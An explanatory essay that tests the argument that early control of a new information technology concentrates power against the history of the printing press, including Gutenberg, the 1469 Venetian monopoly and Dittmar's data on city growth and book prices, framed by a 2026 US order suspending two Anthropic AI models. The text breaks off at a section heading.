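# The Printing Press and the Argument That Early Control of Information Technology Concentrates Power

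## What does the argument about early control say?

According to the early-control argument, whoever holds a new information technology while it is scarce gains power over those who lack it, and may keep that power after others catch up. People who debate artificial intelligence often test this claim against the printing press, which spread through Europe from about 1450 and whose effects historians have had centuries to study. Others cite the same history for the opposing view that a new technology does little to concentrate power until somebody restricts it.

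Both views surfaced in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce barred the AI company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company switched both off for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order rested on "the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, compared the order to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). The US government lifted the controls within three weeks. Some European lawmakers nevertheless described the American power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to secure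 AI of its own, as Sobhan (2026) noted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Kessler was concerned about what people might do with a technology once it spreads, while the lawmakers were concerned about depending on whoever has it first, which is the concern that the early-control argument develops.

### The argument in four steps

1. A new information technology starts in few hands.
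2. Those hands gain influence, money or force from it.
3. The gain lasts, or its holders can make it last, beyond the period of scarcity.
4. Wide use would remove the gain.

Step 4 is best read as a claim about wide use that comes soon enough. Otherwise it would seem to conflict with step 3, since a gain that outlasts scarcity is one that wide use did not remove. Wide use may come too late because the first holder uses the lead to slow diffusion, meaning the spread of the technology to other people, cities or countries, which prolongs scarcity. Or the holder may turn the lead into something that no longer depends on the technology, such as land, an army or a fortune, before the technology comes into common use (the stage at which so many people can use it that having it gives no advantage). The argument therefore depends a good deal on the lag, the time between the first holder's getting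 a capability and others' getting the same one.

Step 3 also combines two explanations for a lasting gain that are easy to confuse. One is that being first makes the gain last, because early profits pay for the next improvement. The other is that the gain lasts because a ruler forbids competitors. People who blame restriction for concentrated power can accept steps 1 and 2 and the second explanation without changing their view.

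People draw two opposing policies from these steps. One is to end the scarcity by publishing the designs, letting others copy them and helping those who are behind. LeCun argued for this in a speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He worried that most people would get their information through a handful of companies, and he proposed an open AI system that any country could adapt. The other policy is to leave the technology scarce for a while and to watch or restrain whoever holds it, through inspections, legal duties or a power to stop a release. Anthropic accepted a version of this even while objecting to the June directive, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process with clear rules.

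The four steps cannot settle which policy is better, because they leave out how much harm a technology does once everybody has it. They also leave out who does the restraining, and a government that can hold back a company's technology has some early control itself. S&P Global reported that Kessler told lawmakers that, after the June episode, companies know the export-control bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Anyone who rejects step 3 outright has little reason to want either policy on these grounds, since they expect the lead to fade on its own.

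Step 1 of the argument is the easiest to check. It fails if many parties got the technology at about the same time, or if the first holder could keep the method from rivals only briefly. Step 2 fails if the first holders ended up no richer or stronger than their neighbours, or if most of the benefits went to others, such as buyers who paid less for books or authors who never owned a press. Account books and court records can show who made money, but influence is much harder to trace. Evidence that a printer was poor therefore does not show that nobody gained power from printing.

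Step 3 needs more careful testing. A city that had presses early may still be richer a century later than a city that got them late, but this is weak evidence for step 3 because printers presumably went first to places that were already rich, literate or well connected. A fair test compares places that were alike beforehand, or uses an accident that sent the technology to one place and not to another. If the early starter's lead disappears in that comparison, the result counts against step 3. If the lead survives only where the law kept competitors out, the legal restriction explains most of it.

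A technology that came into common use would be evidence against step 4 if power stayed with the people who already held it, or became concentrated again in a related group, such as those who controlled paper, distribution or credit.

### Innis and the monopolies of knowledge

The argument has an ancestor in the idea of "monopolies of knowledge", which the Canadian economic historian Harold Innis set out in *Empire and Communications* (1950). The essays in *The Bias of Communication* (Innis, 1951) support the same thesis in more detail. A monopoly of knowledge is, roughly, one group's control over what a society can record, learn and pass on. Innis thought that such monopolies grew up around particular media, including clay, stone, papyrus, parchment and paper. Often they depended on a scarce skill. "A complex system of writing becomes the possession of a special class", Innis wrote, and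 his examples include the priests and scribes of Egypt, whose script was difficult.

The case closest to printing is parchment, which is made from animal skins. On Innis's account, writers in western Europe turned to it when the Arab conquests cut them off from Egyptian papyrus. Any farming region could produce parchment and it lasted extremely well, but copying a large book onto it took so long that copies were few, and monasteries held most of them. Old texts survived only if somebody recopied them from papyrus rolls into parchment books. The people who had parchment therefore chose which texts to preserve, and they favoured Christian works over pagan ones.

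Then paper arrived from China, by way of Baghdad, Spain and Italy. By the end of the fourteenth century it cost one-sixth as much as parchment in Italy, and merchants, lawyers and universities were writing a great deal outside the monasteries. The monks' monopoly weakened, and according to Innis another followed, held by guilds of copyists in the large cities. Their high prices gave others a reason to look for a mechanical method of copying, which came from Germany, "on the margin of the area dominated by copyists".

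This sequence fits the first three steps well enough: a scarce medium, control by a few people, and an advantage that lasted for centuries. It fits step 4 poorly. The monasteries lost their monopoly because a cheaper material came in from outside, not because everybody acquired parchment, and the newcomers then built a monopoly of their own. If Innis was right about the general pattern, spreading an existing technology may matter less than leaving room for the next one.

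Innis gives at least one example of the opposite. In nineteenth-century Britain, taxes on paper and advertising protected the dominant position of *The Times*. Parliament had removed those taxes by 1861, and the number of newspapers and their circulation then rose rapidly. The same medium became cheaper to use and the monopoly broke down, as step 4 predicts. But the taxes had held back competition, so the example is at least as useful to people who blame restriction for concentrated power.

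Innis covers whole centuries in a sentence and seldom considers what else might have caused a change. The account of the papyrus trade relies on the Belgian historian Henri Pirenne, whose account later historians have disputed. Innis admitted in the preface that "I may have extended the theory of monopoly to undue limits". The essays are probably best treated as a source of hypotheses that need checking against prices, dates and names.

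### Copying, blocks and type

Before printing, Europeans copied books by hand. A scribe's hundredth copy took about as long as the first, and each copy could introduce new mistakes.

Woodblock printing removes the need to write out a page again for each copy. A carver cuts the whole page in mirror image into a block of wood, leaving the characters raised. The printer then inks the block, lays paper on it and rubs. The block can print a great many copies of that page, but no other page. The oldest surviving dated printed book was made from blocks in China in 868. Innis puts the number of characters in ordinary Chinese use at four to five thousand, which helps explain why printers would carve whole pages rather than keep a stock of separate characters. He adds that printing the Chinese classics this way depended on large-scale state support.

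Movable type consists of reusable single letters. In the method that became standard in Europe, a craftsman cuts a letter on the end of a steel punch and hammers it into softer metal, leaving a letter-shaped hollow. The stamped metal goes into an adjustable mould, which a caster fills with an alloy that melts at a low temperature and keeps its size as it cools. A compositor arranges the finished letters into lines and pages. Workers coat them with an oil-based ink, and a press pushes the paper against them with strong, even pressure. After the print run, workers take the pages of type apart and reuse the letters.

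If preparing an edition costs *F*, and the paper and labour for each copy cost *v*, then the average cost per copy in an edition of *n* copies is *F*/*n* + *v*. For a scribe *F* is close to zero and *v* is high, while for a printer *F* is high and *v* is low, so printed copies become cheap only when the printer makes and sells many. Readers gain from cheaper copies, and people with capital gain because the printer has to pay for type, paper and wages before selling any. Both supporters and opponents of the early-control argument can therefore use the formula to support their case.

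### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers process enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the weights a little at a time to bring the model's output closer to what the developer wants. Compute is the computing power needed to train a model or to run it afterwards. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

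An AI company's costs are structured like a printer's, with a very large *F* for training and a small *v* for each answer. But a fifteenth-century printer could not quickly take back all the books he had sold, whereas customers of a closed model never hold the weights. They send questions to the company's computers and receive answers, so the company can cut them off. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* that the June directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and the company cut off its customers late the same day.

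Some developers publish the weights instead. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run such an open-weight model, alter it and pass it on, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. But LeCun, who favours openness, said in the speech Belshaw transcribed that the big language models need enormous amounts of memory and computing power. A published model may therefore be free to copy but require hardware that most people who want to run it cannot afford.

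### What "control" can mean

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "control", which can mean owning the machine, deciding what it may produce or deciding who may use it. Different people often hold these powers.

A ruler or a church could control what a printer published without owning the press. One way was licensing, which required a text or a printer to have official approval before printing. A ruler could also grant a privilege, an exclusive right to print in a certain place or to print a certain text or class of books. Control over users includes control over readers, which does not require owning the texts and is older than the press. In a letter of 1199 that Innis quotes, Pope Innocent III objected to translations of scripture because, he said, the mysteries of the faith were not for everybody everywhere.

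Control was divided in the same way in the Anthropic case. The company owned the weights, and its safeguards limited what Fable 5 would produce, mainly to keep users from its strongest cybersecurity abilities. The Commerce Department decided which nationalities could use the model. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described this power over access as passing from the AI companies to the government. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, used the old word "licensing" for a system whose rules the administration had still not published that October.

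The meaning of each step in the argument depends on what "control" means. "Few hands" in step 1 may mean few owners, few censors or few permitted users, and a society can have one of these without the others. Step 4 is the most vulnerable to this ambiguity. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 was a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" when the order came. That is wide use by most standards, yet one letter to the company ended it. Step 4 requires wide use to remove the owner's advantage, but this kind of use could hardly do that, because every user still depended on the owner and rivals would need machines of their own.

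## Who controlled printing at first, and did they keep an advantage?

Around 1450 only a few men in Mainz, a German town on the Rhine, knew how to print with movable type. Johannes Gutenberg, the goldsmith who led the work, had no patent, and no ruler had forbidden others to print. He depended on secrecy and borrowed money, which protected his position only briefly.

### How the technique left Mainz

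Gutenberg was guarding a secret before he worked in Mainz. In 1439 he faced charges before the Strasbourg city council, where witnesses described his business. According to *Gutenberg and his time in data*, he and several citizens had formed a partnership to make mirrors for pilgrims travelling to Aachen, then a second one around an art that the partners had to keep secret. One partner, Andreas Dritzehn, borrowed heavily and pawned a ring to pay his share, but died before he saw a profit. Dittmar (2011) reports in *Information Technology and Economic Change* that Gutenberg sent a servant to Dritzehn's house to dismantle a press and bring back the parts before the heirs could get them.

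Witnesses also mentioned an object in four pieces, which Gutenberg wanted someone to separate so that nobody could tell what it was for. The printer and historian Theodore De Vinne concluded that it was a mould for casting type, according to History of Information's *Gutenberg Begins Experimentation on Printing*. That is a guess, and later evidence makes it less likely. Dittmar cites analysts who used a computer to study a papal bull that Gutenberg printed in 1456 and found hundreds of different versions of each letter. Letters cast from a single stamped hollow should look almost the same. Gutenberg may therefore have been casting only a few letters at a time, and other printers may have worked out how to make type in bulk, in which case he never had the finished technique to himself.

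The metal used for type was difficult to copy. It had to be hard but not brittle, free of pores and resistant to corrosion. Printers achieved this with precise proportions of lead, tin and antimony, which they kept as a trade secret. The first known book to explain how to make type, Biringuccio's *Pirotechnia*, appeared only in 1540, about ninety years after the first press.

But anyone who ran a printing shop had to teach the secret of printing to their workers. Most of the printers who set up presses across Europe before 1500 had been apprentices of Gutenberg and his partners, or had learned from former apprentices, and Dittmar notes that almost all of them were German. Printers shared the secret as a trade, so no single firm, town or ruler controlled it. Secrecy kept out untrained people, but a trained printer could still leave and take the knowledge with him.

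Bridwell Library's *Beginnings in Mainz* records that Johann Fust, an investor in Mainz, sued Gutenberg in November 1455 for repayment of two enormous loans. The loans had paid for a joint venture called "the work of the books", probably the first printed Latin Bible. Fust went on to print in Mainz with Peter Schoeffer.

The Mainz shops appear to have had the technique to themselves for less than ten years, since printers were working in Bamberg and Strasbourg well before the war that people often credit with spreading it. In October 1462 the troops of Adolf, one of two rivals for the archbishopric, captured Mainz and exiled its citizens, which stopped printing there for a time, according to Princeton University Library's *Fust and Schoeffer in Mainz*. Needham and White, in *Beyond Mainz*, find the war a plausible explanation for the first printers in Cologne and for Sweynheym and Pannartz,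 the two Germans who brought printing to Italy. Some early Dutch printing, however, has no clear connection with Mainz.

After that, printing spread widely but thinly. By Dittmar's count, 205 of 1,811 historic cities, or about one in nine, had a press by 1500. Within today's borders, Italy had 56 of these cities, Germany 40 and England 3. Of Europe's hundred largest cities, 40 still had no press. Other counts of printing places are higher because Dittmar leaves out presses in monasteries and treats neighbouring places such as Westminster and London as one city.

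Cost, as well as secrecy, limited the number of printers. A printer who could not make type had to buy it, and a complete set of equipment cost between 250 and 600 livres in the early 1500s. A livre was worth 18.7 grams of silver and a Paris craftsman earned about 4.4 grams a day, so the cheapest set cost more than 1,000 days' wages and the most expensive about 2,550, or roughly 4 to 10 years of work, not including paper.

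Most printers needed a backer, and some wandered from town to town until they found one. Two professors at the Sorbonne set up the first press in Paris. Historians whom Dittmar cites believe that the interests of particular merchants, patrons and religious houses influenced where presses went more than any careful search for profit did. Much of the early control over printing thus lay with people who lacked the skill to make type themselves.

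Mainz gained little from being first. Printers set up shop in about 240 more towns after 1470, according to Princeton University Library's *Epilogue*, and about a dozen towns, led by Venice and Paris, came to dominate the trade. Schoeffer and his heirs kept printing in Mainz into the sixteenth century, but the town never led the trade again. Step 1 of the early-control argument holds for trained printers as a group, who were few for decades, but it is much weaker for Gutenberg or for Mainz.

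### The Venetian monopoly of 1469

Johannes of Speyer, a German printer in Venice, briefly had the legal protection that Gutenberg lacked. He may have been in Mainz in 1460–61, in close contact with printers around Gutenberg. Barbieri (2021), in *Re-reading the dossier about the Venetian prototypographers Johann and Wendelin from Spira*, thinks that he left for Italy soon after the troops took Mainz. By September 1469 he had become the first person to print in Venice, with two editions of Cicero's letters (100 and 300 copies) and 100 copies of Pliny's *Natural History*. The Pliny sold for 8 ducats, a month's pay for a head workman.

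On 18 September, Venice's councillors granted Johannes an exclusive right to print in the city and its territory for five years. History of Information's *Johannes de Spira Becomes the First Printer in Venice* quotes a translation of the grant, under which nobody else was to have the "desire, possibility, strength or daring" to print there. Offenders would pay a fine and lose their equipment and books. The councillors also banned importing printed books for sale, with the same penalty. This was much broader than an exclusive right to one text. If officials had enforced it, Johannes would have decided which printed books Venetians could buy, and at what price.

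The councillors do not seem to have thought Johannes's monopoly remarkable, as Venice had long given monopolies to foreigners who brought in new skills. Kostylo, in *From gunpowder to print*, mentions more than a thousand petitions from inventors and craftsmen in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, on subjects that ranged from gunpowder and soap to a special kind of lasagne. The councillors' stated purpose in restricting printing to Johannes was to help him with his wages and household costs so that he would expand the business.

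Johannes died within months, by 1470 at the latest, while printing Augustine's *City of God*. His brother Wendelin finished the book and added verses promising to stay in Venice, which Barbieri reads as a possible hint that he wanted the privilege renewed. He did not get the renewal, and someone noted in the margin of the register that the grant was now invalid because the master had died. Kostylo (2008), in *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's monopoly 1469*, adds that the government never again gave a printer such wide protection and issued no printing privileges at all for the next seventeen years.

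The trade then grew quickly. Historians know the names of at least fifty printers who worked in Venice between 1469 and 1480. Kikuchi (2014), in *La production incunable vénitienne et le milieu du livre*, counts 98 Venetian editions for 1469–71, 200 for 1475–77, 453 for 1490–92 and 494 in just two years, 1499–1500. By 1478 Venice was producing more editions than any other city in Europe.

Kostylo writes that Venice would never have become Europe's fastest-growing publishing centre if the monopoly had run its full term. Some evidence supports this view. The historian Konrad Haebler pointed out that about a dozen new printers opened shops in Rome and elsewhere in Italy in 1470, while only two, Nicolas Jenson and Christopher Valdarfer, did so in Venice. Even a few months of monopoly may have put printers off. But another historian, Horatio Brown, thought the grant was closer to a diploma of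 merit and that nobody meant to enforce it strictly. If Brown was right, Johannes's death removed much less of an obstacle.

"Never" is too strong, because the five-year monopoly would have ended in September 1474 and Venice took first place in 1478. A full five-year monopoly might have cost the city several years, or sent Jenson to another port permanently, but nobody can tell which from the Venetian record alone. Some of the growth that followed the lapse would have happened even if the monopoly had continued, because production was rising across Europe. History of Information gives about 325 to 350 surviving editions for the period up to 1469, more than 400 for 1470–71 and nearly 800 for 1472–73.

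Comparing Venice with other Italian cities does not help much either. Milan offered a similar exclusive right to Antonio Planella in 1470, but he never used it, so Milan's trade was also open, yet it ended up with far fewer presses than Venice. Rome had printers before Venice did, but its printing trade went into crisis in the late 1470s. Venice also had a large port, merchants with capital and a university nearby in Padua. An open market was probably necessary for such fast growth, but it was clearly not enough.

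Only Johannes's death was accidental. The councillors chose not to renew the monopoly, perhaps because they could see other printers arriving. In that case, the trade's early growth helped to end the monopoly, as well as benefiting from its end. The episode does show that a large printing industry could develop without a legal monopoly to protect the first investor, although the councillors had feared that Johannes might give up without one.

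Printing in Venice was not equally open to everyone after the monopoly ended. Kikuchi (2021) notes in *Competition and Collaboration in the Venetian Book World* that anyone could in principle set up as a printer there. However, two companies with German money behind them, Jenson's and John of Cologne's, dominated the trade until about 1480. John had married Johannes's widow, Paola, in 1471, and three years later his new company absorbed Wendelin's business. The two rival groups joined forces in 1479. Paola and her children appear in the contract, and Barbieri describes her as an important investor in her own right. The first printer's family thus kept a share of the business, through capital and marriage, for a decade after losing the exclusive right.

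Venice also overshadowed its neighbours without banning their presses. Output in Padua, which Venice ruled, fell sharply from 1479. Venice later granted privileges, mostly to printers in the city itself, and Kikuchi thinks these contributed to the decline of printing on the mainland. But the fall in Padua began before the privileges, when Venice's advantage came from its size, credit and trade routes.

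### The first large customers

People other than printers could also gain from printing, and some of them probably gained more influence than printers did. Some of Gutenberg's earliest products were Latin grammars for schools, and others were official documents that the Church needed in large numbers.

The best-documented case is an indulgence, a certificate that released its holder from punishment for sins, in this case in return for a contribution. Pope Nicholas V had granted it to raise money to defend Cyprus against the Ottomans. Sales began in early 1454 with handwritten forms, of which about twenty survive. One buyer that April gave 15 silver groschen. In late summer Paulinus Chappe, the Cypriot noble who organised the campaign, hired Gutenberg to print the forms. A copy sold in Erfurt on 22 October 1454 is the earliest firmly dated piece of European printing, according to Princeton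 University Library's *The Beginning of Printing in Mainz*. The library's curators presume that Gutenberg's shop printed thousands.

For some months the shop kept the indulgence page set in type under the control of the indulgence officials, who ordered more copies as they needed them and had the year changed from 1454 to 1455. Afterwards somebody presumably melted down the small type made for the job, so that nobody could use it to forge certificates. The Church therefore controlled both the text and the equipment for this job without owning a press. Printing gave it more forms than scribes could have produced in the time.

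A rival with the same press could have printed the same words, but few people would have paid for them without the pope's authority behind them. The Church also had wide reach already, with clergy in every town to announce the sale. Printing extended that reach but did not free the Church from its internal politics. The archbishop of Mainz received the papal document in the summer of 1453 and waited almost a year before he allowed its proclamation.

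Two years later a Mainz printer, probably Gutenberg, produced a bull (a formal papal letter) by the next pope, Calixtus III, in both Latin and German. It could reach people who knew no Latin as well as priests. Calixtus wanted Christians to pray daily at the midday bell for unity against the Ottomans. But he spent his three years in office trying, with little success, to get Christian rulers to stop quarrelling and fight together. Printing helped him spread the request but apparently did little to make the rulers obey it.

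Secular rulers also bought printing. Texts about political and administrative life, which would include a prince's ordinances, make up 9.8% of the German editions in the database that Kikuchi used, compared with 1.2% of the Venetian ones. The true German share may be higher, because official notices were often single sheets that people rarely kept. A ruler who printed an ordinance could send the same wording to every town at once, without relying on each clerk's copy. This made administration easier, but a count of editions cannot show whether subjects became more obedient.

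These customers complicate step 2 of the early-control argument. The pope and the German princes were powerful before any press existed, and they gained from printing while it was scarce by hiring printers. Gutenberg had the technique first, but he was in court over his debts at the time.

### Did cities with early presses grow faster?

The best quantitative test of a lasting advantage compares cities. Dittmar examined whether cities that got a press between 1450 and 1500 did better afterwards than similar cities that did not. He looked for local effects because economists had found no effect of printing on national productivity or income per person.

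He took the locations of presses from a British Library catalogue of incunabula (books printed before 1501) and from two histories of printing. Income figures for individual cities do not exist for this period, so he used population instead, which historians have estimated at hundred-year intervals for cities that ever reached 5,000 inhabitants. Population is a reasonable stand-in for prosperity because more people died in early modern cities than were born there, so a city grew only if it attracted migrants, usually with better wages.

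The basic calculation relates each city's growth, ln(population in 1600 / population in 1500), to whether it had an early press. The controls include the city's size in 1500, its country, whether it was a capital, whether it had a university, a seaport or a navigable river, whether it stood on a Roman site, and how far local institutions protected property from the ruler. Growth is measured in log points, so an advantage of 0.19 means that the city's population ended up about 21% larger than it otherwise would have been.

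| Comparison | Period | Advantage of cities with an early press (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 1500–1600 | 0.20 |
| No controls | 1500–1800 | 0.07 |
| With controls | 1400–1500 | 0.07 (not statistically significant) |
| With controls | 1500–1600 | 0.19 |
| With controls | 1500–1700 | 0.26 |
| With controls | 1500–1800 | 0.30 |
| With distance from Mainz as instrument | 1500–1600 | 0.58 |

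Cities that got presses did not grow noticeably faster than others before 1500 (third row). Most presses arrived late in the fifteenth century, so if printers had simply chosen cities that were already booming, those cities should have been growing faster before then.

The rows without controls seem to show the advantage fading, from 20 points over one century to 7 over three, while the rows with controls show it rising to 0.30. The difference comes largely from city size. Cities with early presses averaged about 23,500 inhabitants in 1500 and the others about 7,200, and large cities tended to grow more slowly than small ones. On Dittmar's figures, a city twice as large as another in 1500 would grow about 0.21 log points less by 1600 and 0.44 less by 1800. A comparison without controls is therefore biased against the printing cities, and the bias grows with the length of the period. The controlled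 figure is the better one for the early-control argument, but it depends on the model estimating the effect of size correctly, and few small cities had a press to check that estimate against.

Most of the gain came in the sixteenth century. Dittmar follows a fixed set of 202 cities and finds that those with early presses gained 0.34 log points in that century, 0.13 in the seventeenth and 0.19 in the eighteenth, though the last two figures are not statistically significant. The early cities seem to have kept their lead, but there is no clear evidence that it grew after the sixteenth century. By then the method of making type was no longer secret, so this gives some support to step 3.

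The benefit of printing stayed in the printing towns partly because books were heavy, easily damaged by damp and expensive to transport. Sending 21 of them from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. Printers in another town often found it cheaper to reprint a book than to import it. People outside the printing towns had to rely on travelling traders. Print shops also brought scholars, merchants and craftsmen together and attracted paper mills and students.

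Merchants had particular reason to value printing. The first known printed mathematics book, published in Treviso in 1478, taught commercial arithmetic, and printers produced hundreds of manuals for merchants between 1480 and 1550. Consistent with this, seaports in the fixed set of cities that had an early press grew 1.39 log points more over 1500–1600 than those without one, which amounts to a population about four times as large. Among cities without a seaport, the advantage was only 0.10 log points and not statistically significant. The port figure is based on just 16 cities with presses and 29 without, so its exact size is unreliable. If the pattern is right, a press helped mainly where people could combine it with cheap transport and long-distance trade.

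### Distance from Mainz

Statistical controls only account for measured differences between cities, and printers may have seen good prospects in a city for reasons the data don't capture. Dittmar therefore used distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning a factor that affects which cities got a press but has no other connection with their later growth. Printers carried the technique outward from Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to get it, whatever their prospects.

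If one city was 2.7 times as far from Mainz as another (one unit on a logarithmic scale), its probability of having a press by 1500 was about 0.06 lower, and it grew about 0.03 log points less over the next century. If distance affected growth only through presses, dividing 0.03 by 0.06 gives the effect of a press. These rounded numbers give 0.5, and the exact ones give Dittmar's estimate of 0.58, or a population about 78% larger.

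The estimate relies on the assumption that distance from Mainz affected cities only through printing. Mainz lies on the Rhine, near the middle of western Europe's trade, so being close to it may have helped a city in other ways. If the extra distance set a city back by just 0.01 log points for reasons unrelated to printing, that alone would add about 0.17 to the estimate.

Dittmar found that distance from Mainz did not predict a city's growth in the century before printing, its size in 1500 or whether it had a university in 1450. His result also held when he added distance from Wittenberg, where Martin Luther began the Reformation. When he replaced distance from Mainz with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg, he found no significant effect. This last test is weaker than it seems because its estimates include −14.25 for Paris, a figure so extreme that distance from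 Paris probably did almost nothing to predict which cities had a press.

A second difficulty is that 0.58 is three times the ordinary estimate of 0.19. If printers had picked cities with good prospects, correcting for that choice should have made the estimate smaller. Dittmar suggests that whether a city had a press is a crude measure of its whole culture of print, which was richer near Mainz, and that the instrument picks up more of that culture. If so, 0.58 is no longer the effect of getting a press early. He also considers whether the cities near Mainz had more to gain from printing. Northern Italy arguably had better institutions than the south and was closer to Mainz, but leaving out all the Italian cities still gives an estimate over 0.67.

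The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error of 0.29 gives a conventional 95% range from about 0.01 to 1.15, or from almost no effect to a tripling of the population. Neighbouring cities shared wars, harvests and trade routes, so the 410 cities provide less independent information than 410 unrelated cities would. The smaller estimate of 0.19 is safer to use, though unmeasured differences between cities could partly explain that association too.

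War also complicates the comparison, and no instrumental variable corrects for it. Printing cities in the Netherlands grew more slowly than other cities there between 1500 and 1600. In Germany, where printing began, their advantage without controls was only 4 points, and over 1500–1800 they fell behind. Both regions suffered long wars between Catholics and Protestants. Printers had helped to spread the Reformation, so having a press early brought some cities a conflict that they might otherwise have avoided. Dittmar accepts that the wars were therefore not entirely independent of printing, and that they may have cancelled some of its economic benefits.

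### Growth and political power

Even if Dittmar's estimates are exactly right, they measure population growth, not power. A growing city has more taxpayers and perhaps more soldiers, but its ruler may live elsewhere and spend the money on other things. The estimates also don't show who made the laws or whose orders people followed.

In the same data, political power appears to have done more for city growth than printing did. Being a capital was associated with an extra 0.95 log points of growth between 1500 and 1600, five times the figure for an early press, and with 1.98 by 1800. Rulers brought courts, offices and spending with them. London had an early press, but it was also the capital of England, so printers don't deserve most of the credit for its rise.

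The early-control argument also concerns relative position. Dittmar estimates that printing accounted for at least 18% of city growth in the sixteenth century. His estimate rests on the assumption that presses in some cities did not slow the growth of others, and he offers evidence for it. If he is right, the early cities became more prosperous without making other cities smaller. Padua's printers did lose business to Venice, but losing customers to a bigger competitor is much less serious than being brought under its control.

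People within a printing city also did not all gain equally. Dittmar finds that the wages of skilled workers rose relative to those of unskilled workers after presses arrived. Merchants, lawyers, officials and teachers bought most of the books. The gains seem to have gone more to a fairly broad urban middle class than to press owners, although most people lived in the countryside and were left out.

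### Fifty years with few rules

Nearly all of this early development took place before governments seriously restricted printing. The Venetian grant of 1469 and the unused one in Milan were exceptions, but neither had much time to take effect. Printing was new, so the existing guilds had no rules for it, and Venice's printers had no guild until 1549. In a shorter account of his research, Dittmar writes that scribes, princes and the Church did not resist printing.

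European printing became concentrated before there was much law to keep competitors out, which counts against the view that only legal restriction concentrates power. By 1500 a dozen towns dominated the trade, and in Venice two companies had controlled much of the trade there for a decade. The secrecy of the skill and the price of equipment had been enough to limit competition. These barriers did not protect the first printers for long, however, because apprentices could leave and investors could back somebody else.

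Regulation came later, often at printers' request. After competition had driven many out of business, the remaining printers in Venice began to request exclusive rights to particular books, which the city granted regularly from the 1490s. In 1515 it appointed an official to review what they printed. Dittmar's cities therefore got their presses in an open period, but most of the growth he measured came in a more regulated one. Some of the lead they kept after 1500 may have come from rules that favoured established printers, and his figures cannot be used to separate this effect from the benefit of starting early.

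## When did printing become common, and did influence become more equal?

By 1500 most of Europe's largest cities had a printing press, but most Europeans could not read and few labourers could afford a book. Whether printing was already common depends on what counts as using it. Some people owned presses, others got their words printed, and many more read the results. These groups grew at different speeds, so the date when printing became common varies by as much as 250 years depending on which group is measured.

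| Measure | Evidence | Date it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a press | 60 of the 100 largest cities had one | 1500 |
| Outsiders in print | Critics of established authority sold pamphlets in large numbers | 1517–20 in Germany, 1640s in England |
| Book prices | 200 pages cost less than a day of a labourer's wages | Late 1500s |
| Rival printers | Four in ten printing cities still had only one firm | Later than 1575 |
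| Literacy | About half of adults could sign their names | After 1750 in England |

Cities with a press are easy to count, but the count reveals little about who could use one, and it depends on which cities are included. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) follows the historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin in describing the press as nearly universal in Western Europe by 1480. Yet only about one historic city in nine had a press by 1500. Both statements can be roughly true, because printers went to the big cities first and most cities were small.

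The number of rival printers in a city is a better guide to whether people had any choice. In *New Media and Market Structure*, Dittmar and Seabold (2017) found printing firms in 83 European cities in 1500, and 42% of those cities had only one firm. By 1575, 188 cities had printing firms, and 40% had only one. The number of cities with at least two firms therefore grew from about 48 to about 113, but by this measure the typical printing city became no more competitive.

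### How far book prices fell

The best evidence on prices is in *The Economic Origins of Modern Science* (Dittmar, 2019), which collects more than 1,600 sales of printed books between 1460 and 1625. About half are purchases by Christopher Columbus's son Hernando Colón, who bought books in 41 cities and recorded what he paid. In Antwerp on 29 July 1531, he bought one for 8 negmit, a fortieth of a gold ducat. The Pliny printed in Venice in 1469 had cost 8 ducats, though it was an enormous book.

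To compare prices in different currencies, Dittmar converted them into days of a labourer's wages per page. Measured this way, prices fell by 2.4% a year. At that rate, a book that cost 100 days' wages would cost about 9 days' wages a century later (100 × 0.976^100 ≈ 9).

Part of this fall in price occurred because the books themselves changed. Dittmar therefore adjusted for page format, illustrations, coloured ink, binding, parchment and 37 subject categories. The adjusted price fell by 1.7% a year, which leaves about 18% of the original price after a century (0.983^100). The adjusted figure is better for judging how much more efficient printers became. The unadjusted figure is probably more relevant to a reader with little money, since a small, plain copy contains the same words as a handsome one.

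Older estimates, which draw on the economic historians Gregory Clark and Jan Luiten van Zanden, show book prices falling by about two-thirds by 1500 and then changing little or slowly. *How the medium shapes the message* (Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo, 2017) still gives a fall of nearly two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. Dittmar's figures are similar for that period, since a fall of 2.4% a year for fifty years leaves about 30% of the original price. But for the period after 1500, he disagrees with the older estimates. He found no significant change in the trend in 1518–55 or 1556–1618, so on his evidence books kept getting cheaper at much the same rate for another century.

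Differences in method explain at least some of the gap. Clark used valuations of property in English estates and did not adjust for the kind of book. An estate might include old volumes, and appraisers may have paid more attention to expensive books than to pamphlets. Van Zanden calculated Dutch prices from the cost of inputs and an assumption about how printers turned them into books, rather than using sale prices. This method could miss a fall in prices that came from printers accepting smaller profits. English and Dutch prices may also really have behaved differently from prices in the places where Colón shopped.

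Dittmar's price series is weakest at the beginning. His chart shows the price of 200 pages falling from nearly 100 days' wages in the 1460s to less than one day's by 1600, but a steady decline of 2.4% a year would have left it above three days' wages. Either prices dropped faster in the first decades or the few early prices are untypical. In *Historic trends in book production*, AI Impacts judged the early price data it had too sparse to be meaningful. The continuing fall after about 1510 is therefore better established than the size of the initial drop.

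### What happened when a printer died

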